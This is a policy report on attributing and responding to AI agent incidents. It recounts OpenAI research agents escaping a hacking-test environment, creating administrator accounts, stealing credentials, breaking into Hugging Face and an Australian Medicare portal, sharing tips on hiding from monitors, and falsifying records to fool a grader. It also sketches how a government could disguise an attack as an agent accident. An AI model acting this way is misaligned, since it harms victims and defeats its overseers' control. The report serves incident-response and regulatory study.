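Better information can weaken deterrence by making the remaining evidence look less convincing. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, the United States watches for attacks from North Korean servers. The chance of an alarm is 75 percent if there is an attack and 25 percent if there is not. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 percent sure. With these numbers, North Korea attacks at one opportunity in four. Half the alarms are then genuine, which just meets the United States' threshold, and it retaliates after two thirds of alarms.

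Now suppose American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of all attacks. They can be certain who made those attacks, but an alarm without the code is now more likely to be false. At the old rate of attack, only 40 percent of such alarms would be genuine, too few for the United States to retaliate. North Korea can exploit this doubt, and its attacks rise to one opportunity in three.

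Signed identifiers for AI agents might have the same effect. If investigators expect a developer's agents to carry a signature, they may be too quick to clear the developer when an attacking agent doesn't have one.

Better detection can also make the defender less sure who attacked. In another example, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, correctly identifies the rest, and can be certain that any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Iran then learns to detect all of Israel's attacks, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, only about 38 percent of the attacks that look Saudi would be Saudi, and Iran needs 75 percent confidence to retaliate. Saudi Arabia can now attack freely. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran soon loses confidence that attacks that look Israeli come from Israel. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever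 they can.

Volunteers who search the web for agents' posts could cause a mild version of this problem if they keep finding activity that nobody can trace to a developer. These discoveries may still be useful, such as for warning the websites' owners.

Reducing false alarms is one of the improvements that always help deterrence in the model. In the North Korean example, cutting the chance of a false alarm from 25 to 12.5 percent would reduce attacks from one in four opportunities to one in seven. An AI incident that nobody directed is much like a false alarm, because it looks to the victim like a deliberate attack. By preventing such accidents, developers would therefore also make it easier for governments to deter deliberate attacks.

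The examples use chosen numbers, so they show what can happen but not how often. The model also assumes that attackers understand how well the defender can detect them and weigh the risk of retaliation. When nobody directed an agent, a threat can work only by making its developer more careful. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends that governments retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and show restraint when it isn't.

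### Accidents and attacks between rivals

In 1998, the US Defense Department discovered intrusions into military networks while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The timing made a hostile explanation seem natural, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The traffic came from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. According to Baliga and colleagues, the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

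An AI accident could be just as easy to misread. Suppose an American developer's agent is looking for medical statistics, is blocked, and breaks into a Chinese hospital network during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would find a capable American system inside critical infrastructure. If Americans said the agent had acted alone, the investigators would expect to hear the same after a failed covert operation. Rival laboratories have the same problem on a smaller scale, since an agent that breaks into a competitor's server to find test answers can leave much the same traces as an industrial spy.

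Suppose distrust leads Chinese officials to start with a 50 percent chance that the act was undirected. With the same rates as before, opening the logs raises that chance only to about 78 percent, and refusing lowers it to about 12 percent. But a government would often refuse for innocent reasons, because the logs might reveal secret capabilities to an adversary. The officials should therefore treat a refusal as weaker evidence than these numbers imply, though in a crisis they may not.

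Victims can also mistake an attack for an accident. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year while Iranian staff suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. A government that hacked with an AI agent would not need to hide the attack as well as Stuxnet was hidden. It could admit the agent was its own, express regret and blame a badly configured test.

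A careful government could make the logs support this story. Officials who knew that an agent may resort to hacking when blocked could ask it a harmless question whose answer was only in a rival's protected database. The transcript would contain no order to attack. Investigators would need to know why the officials chose that question and whether the officials had seen similar break-ins before.

A government that wants to disguise an attack could also imitate another country's runaway agents. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate a party that is already under suspicion. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, Russian military hackers used North Korean network addresses, according to American authorities.

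### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about the channel resumed in May 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

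On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab 48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). On September 25, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the initials of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, also quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI incidents".

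Such a channel would be most useful if one government warned the other before the victim had noticed anything. The warning could include the network addresses the agent was using and the credentials it had stolen. An attacker would be reluctant to send this information because it would help the victim end the operation, so an early and detailed warning is evidence that the government did not order the attack. A message that arrives after the victim has complained, and only says that nobody ordered the act, is little more credible than a press statement. A government could also abuse the channel by attacking, taking what it wanted and then reporting an accident. The victim should therefore check whether the warning came in time to prevent any of the damage.

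Governments can't warn of incidents they don't know about. Australia waited almost three months to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare intrusion. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch more incidents early but might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but some would come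 too late to prevent the harm.

On November 10, Bessent said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

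Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19 and afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements released after the talks do not mention that agreement. In any case, the agreement would not cover an accident in a company's test.

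On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for a similar hotline between the West and China. Hà Nội Mới's report on her speech, *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, notes that neither Washington nor Beijing had yet announced whether their own channel was working.

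## Responding before the source is known

According to OpenAI, its agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours on July 11 and 12. The two companies did not connect the intrusion with OpenAI until July 20. A victim that waits to learn whose agents are attacking it will act far too late, so victims and developers need first steps that make sense whoever was responsible and that preserve the evidence for finding out later.

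### The order of response

The steps are much the same as for any computer break-in, but some of the details change when the intruder may be an agent.

1. Contain the activity. The victim disconnects the affected machines from the network and cancels the credentials the intruder is using. The developer pauses any run that might be involved and cuts its network access.
2. Preserve records. Both turn off automatic deletion and copy their logs to storage that no suspect can change. The victim also copies the affected machines' disks and memory. The developer saves the transcripts, the agents' messages to each other and the exact version of the model.
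3. Look for matching indicators. The victim gives its list of addresses, accounts and filenames to hosting companies and model providers, and may ask for a canary search. The developer searches its own logs for the same items, even if it has no particular reason to suspect its own agents.
4. Notify. The victim informs the national cybersecurity agency and anyone whose data or credentials the intruder may have taken. The developer informs every organisation its agents may have reached, and says what it doesn't know yet.
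5. Narrow the explanations, using work orders, approvals, access logs, transcripts and reruns.
6. Restore. Staff rebuild the systems from clean copies once they know how the intruder got in and have closed that route.

The first two steps have to happen almost together. A computer's memory can hold stolen keys and programs that the intruder never saved to disk, and switching the machine off erases it. Responders should therefore disconnect the machine from the network but leave it running until they have copied its memory.

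Investigators sometimes let a human intruder carry on under observation to learn more about them. This is riskier with agents, which can do a lot of damage in the time it takes investigators to write up what they have seen. Agents can also react to a partial response. On the German wiki, agents made backup copies of their pages after noticing that a moderator was deleting them. Responders should try to cut off all known accounts and connections at the same time, so that agents can't use one to replace another.

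Responders also need a safe way to communicate. By July 12, the agents had working credentials for Hugging Face's staff messaging platform, and a week later other agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder may be able to read a response plan discussed over company chat, so phones and newly created accounts are safer.

### First actions under each explanation

The table shows which early actions help under each explanation, and what they can do to the evidence.

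| Action | Developer ordered or tolerated it | Insider acted without permission | Outsider used the model | Agent acted without direction | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy logs and stop automatic deletion | Right, but somebody outside the company should hold a copy | Right | Right | Right | Preserves it |
| Disconnect affected machines | Right | Right | Right | Right | Safe if the machines stay on; an insider may notice |
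| Replace exposed credentials | Right | Right | Right | Right | Safe after copying the old access records; may warn an insider |
| Pause the model's suspicious runs | Right | Right | Right if they are on the developer's servers; no effect on a stolen copy | Right, and urgent | Pausing preserves it; deleting the run destroys it |
| Lock down the weights | Useful as a precaution | Right if the person could reach them | Right, but too late for a copy that has left | Right if the agent could reach them | May prevent reruns unless investigators keep access |
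| Suspend a person's access | Right for the managers involved | Right | Right if a thief is using the log-in | Usually unnecessary | Warns an insider |
| Close a customer account | No use | No use, unless the insider used one | Right | Right if the agent ran on it | Warns the customer; may trigger deletion of the account's data |
| Wipe and rebuild machines | Later | Later | Later | Later | Destroys whatever nobody has copied |

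The first three actions are right under every explanation. Pausing suspicious runs is right under almost every explanation, since it can fail to help only when the activity is on somebody else's machines.

A suspected insider calls for more care. If the company suspends one engineer at noon and starts copying logs at two, the engineer has two hours to call an accomplice or wipe a private laptop. The company should first have only a few people copy the records. It can then replace the whole team's credentials at once, to avoid singling anyone out. If the person is still doing damage, though, stopping them matters more than keeping the inquiry secret.

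When the developer is a suspect, its managers shouldn't control the only copy of the evidence. Outsiders can at least ask the company to preserve its internal documents, as state attorneys general asked OpenAI to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. After such a request, the company would find it much harder to claim that deleting them was routine.

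Responders can have good reason to pause a run even when they think an escape is unlikely. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and an escape would cause $5 million of damage. If the pause would prevent the escape, it is worth its cost whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 percent.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI concedes in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Readers can work out from the report's timeline what different teams knew and where a different working explanation would have led to a different decision.

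| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What they could have done if they had suspected an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no wider response | Alert the security team, close the route to the internet and look for other agents using it |
| June 27 | Responders had traced a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a way into other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Stop the run and check the server for new accounts |
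| July 5–6 | Responders had found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that could run commands on the server | They rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaws and let hacking tests resume on July 7 | Keep the tests closed until they knew whether agents could escape through the new server |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an attack by autonomous agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe | Search its own logs for Hugging Face credentials |

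The trouble had begun on May 8, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access and couldn't open the links. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the package server, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others soon began to answer such notes. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the server.

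Responding to the May sighting could have had a more lasting effect than responding to the later ones. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was partly trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Closing both in May might have kept the model from learning to look for such routes. This is a guess, since OpenAI also found that agents had learned to use improvised channels elsewhere in training.

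The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend on the facts OpenAI gives. Responders knew that the agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. On the evening of June 26, agents had created two administrator accounts on it, which the responders evidently missed. On June 29, agents used their new administrator access to run commands on the server for the first time. If the responders had treated the scan as an intrusion, they would have routinely checked for new accounts. They seem instead to have accepted it as an expected result of a hacking test.

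By July 5, the responders had better evidence and used it to repair the software. They preserved the old server's storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. These were good responses to a software compromise, which ends when somebody fixes the software, but agents with the same task and tools will look for another flaw. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight UTC on July 8, within about a day of the tests resuming. The first secrets were taken from Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

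Restarting the tests was probably the most harmful of these decisions. Stopping the June 27 run alone might have changed little, because other runs would have started in July anyway. If OpenAI had waited another week to restart the tests, the agents in them could not have attacked Hugging Face when they did.

The warnings also failed to reach the right people inside the company. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. One shared record of unusual agent behaviour would have shown the same person the May sighting, the June alert and the July compromise.

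Responding was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts its on-call staff handled that June or how many were harmless. If a hacking test set off ten alerts a day, letting one more run continue would be an understandable mistake, though it would also show that the alerts were useless. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test.

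### Containment from July 19 to July 25

The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the package server's host machine and created another administrator account.

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, they blocked all outgoing connections from the environment in which the agents ran and cut off its access to the package server. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models and locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it.

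Nearly all of these steps would also have been right if the culprit had been an insider or a thief, so OpenAI lost nothing by taking many of them before it had worked out what happened. But on July 29, staff found one more version of the model still in use. A developer can't reliably lock down a model without a complete list of its copies and where they are running.

Responders also wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines. In its report, OpenAI says it preserved the package server's storage and the files on the outside storage account, but it does not mention copies of the wiped machines. If nobody copied them first, some evidence about the attacks on OpenAI's own systems is gone.

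OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The company says the new system would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI bases this claim on its own review of a known incident and gives no false alarm rate. Frequent false alarms could lead staff to take the alerts less seriously over time.

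The lawyer Everett Lupton recommended in Live Science that companies automatically stop a system when something unusual happens. That is sensible, but an automatic stop can fail. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that one failed on September 20, and that the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Responders should therefore confirm that a run has ended.

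### Telling the victim: the Medicare portal

The Australian government has published nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about the Medicare intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The emails and messages show a delay at each end.

The agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, during a review of billions of old agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, eastern Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email came 83 days after the intrusion and 29 days after OpenAI had documented it.

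Agency staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, they began testing the flaw it described, and on September 15 they confirmed that it was real. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

In its message, OpenAI explained that its model had run commands on the server without a password, read program files and settings, and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. But it described the incident as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one, by checking whether the flaw existed. A subject line such as "Our AI agent broke into your server on June 18", followed by a phone call to the national cybersecurity agency, would probably have reached the right people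 sooner.

The delay mattered even if the agent did little harm. The flaw was still there in September, so anyone else who found it could have used it all summer. The agency's own logs from June might also have expired before anyone knew to keep them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying he had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He was right, because a victim can fix a vulnerability and save its logs without knowing why an agent used it. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

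By October, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The volume of records helps to explain why it took until August to find the intrusion, but not the four weeks that followed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify those affected immediately and keep them updated.

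#### What the Australian inquiries have found

Two inquiries have examined the case. The parliamentary committee sent the Prime Minister early advice on October 12. It concluded that the breach showed the need for robust safeguards and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

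The committee has since published a final report with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) says these include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently and punish a company on other evidence. This should make companies less afraid to report early, but it could lead to arguments over whether a regulator would have found the other evidence without the report.

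The second inquiry was a rapid review inside the government. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Another concerns a possible "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. A similar offence for AI could apply without proof that anyone at the company wanted the harm.

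Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the Australian government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to notify.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

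California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to report them.

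| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Injury or death after a theft of weights or a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by its model | Largely the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
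| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |
| Theft of weights | Only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe follows | As in California | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Insider's act | Only if it meets one of the triggers, such as unauthorised access to weights that leads to an injury | As in California | Yes, if the harm or breach is serious enough |
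| Undirected act by an agent | If it causes injury or a catastrophe, or involves the specified deception | As in California | Yes, if the harm or breach is serious enough |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thief could therefore copy a developer's most capable model without triggering a report until somebody was hurt. This is a strange threshold, since other companies and governments would most want to hear about the theft before anyone is hurt.

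Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes the EU's reporting limits of two and 15 days to Article 55 of the AI Act. Those limits come from the code of practice, while Article 55 only requires a report "without undue delay". A developer that hasn't signed the code still has to report, but can argue about what counts as undue. It is also unclear how far the EU's duties extend to a research model that the developer never offers to anyone in Europe.

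#### Why the wiki fell outside American law

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". The agents on the German wiki hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and New York's law was not yet in force.

SB 53's clause on deception comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The researchers found that the agents had shared advice on hiding from human monitors, so one could argue that the deception requirement was met. OpenAI could reply that cheating on research questions through an old wiki doesn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. That reply would be weaker for the Hugging Face incident, where agents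 falsified records to deceive an automated grader and broke into another company. But the developer is the first to judge whether the clause applies, and Johnston is right that a developer could keep quiet about most of these incidents without obviously breaking the law.

European rules covered more, and on September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report was sent. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

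#### What the deadlines would have changed

All three deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. If the Medicare intrusion had qualified, a 15-day limit counted from August 12 would have expired on August 27, and a 72-hour limit on August 15. Either date would have been much better than September 10, but the limits would not have shortened the eight weeks in which OpenAI had the records and had not looked at them. Without a duty to monitor agents, a deadline also gives a developer a mild reason to look less carefully.

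The reports would also have gone to officials in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels. None of these laws simply requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into. A developer could meet every deadline in the table and still leave Services Australia to find out from the news. A better rule would require a developer to notify the victim whenever it has good reason to think its model entered somebody else's system without permission, whoever or whatever was responsible. The deadline would start to run even if the developer didn't yet know whether that was a thief, an insider or the agent itself.

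A duty to report near misses would cover earlier events. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended one in *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the lack of such a duty in Britain among ten weaknesses the committee found. The May sighting and the June 27 alert at OpenAI were near misses, and a regulator told of both might have asked why the tests were continuing.

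Requiring a separate report within three days for every case in which an agent went beyond acceptable bounds would overwhelm regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of such cases, according to an Axios report that Fladgate summarises. Developers could instead report actual intrusions immediately and near misses in a monthly summary, with immediate notice of any near miss in which an agent reached the open internet.

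### Voluntary disclosure and outside investigators

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour, in which a model does something people didn't intend. It promised to publish its own framework within weeks, covering incidents in training, testing and deployment. Such a framework can take effect sooner than a law and cover small incidents that no legislature would list. But the company that writes it can also change it, and decides which cases it covers. The German wiki case would be a fair test of any version, since OpenAI reportedly knew about it for weeks without disclosing it.

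Labeling an incident "misalignment" on a reporting form also presupposes one of the four explanations. In the first days, a developer may not know whether an AI agent acted without direction or an employee with a grudge directed it. If these two kinds of incident have separate reporting channels, the report may be delayed until somebody decides where to send it. Developers could use a single form to report what the model did and whom it affected, and leave the cause blank.

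A more basic problem is that a company that has to notify 100 organisations can't easily find the right person in each one. Shared contact points would fix this. Information Age quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI should go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government hear of an incident. National cybersecurity agencies already take urgent reports at all hours and know whom to call, so they could be the default contact for notices about AI agents. AI developers could each publish a phone number for victims like Hugging Face that suspect an AI agent is responsible but don't know whose it is.

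Outside investigators would help with the evidence. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that "dozens of properly independent people" should have as long as they need. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review of the Hugging Face attack to a plane crash investigation in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is harsh, since OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts. But air accident investigators usually take control of the wreckage by law and don't need the airline's permission to examine it.

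Embedded evaluators are a compromise that companies may accept more readily. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outsiders permanent access to laboratories, and Australia's committee has recommended something similar. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have seen the August 12 entry about Medicare and asked the same day whether anybody had told the Australians. Evaluators would also need the right to inform the victim or a regulator themselves, since otherwise the company could delay notification while it checked its facts.

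American lawmakers may soon be able to demand some answers directly. Ryan had promised hearings if the Democrats won the House, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won both chambers in November. From January, the new committee chairs can subpoena the kind of information that OpenAI declined to give Ryan in the summer.
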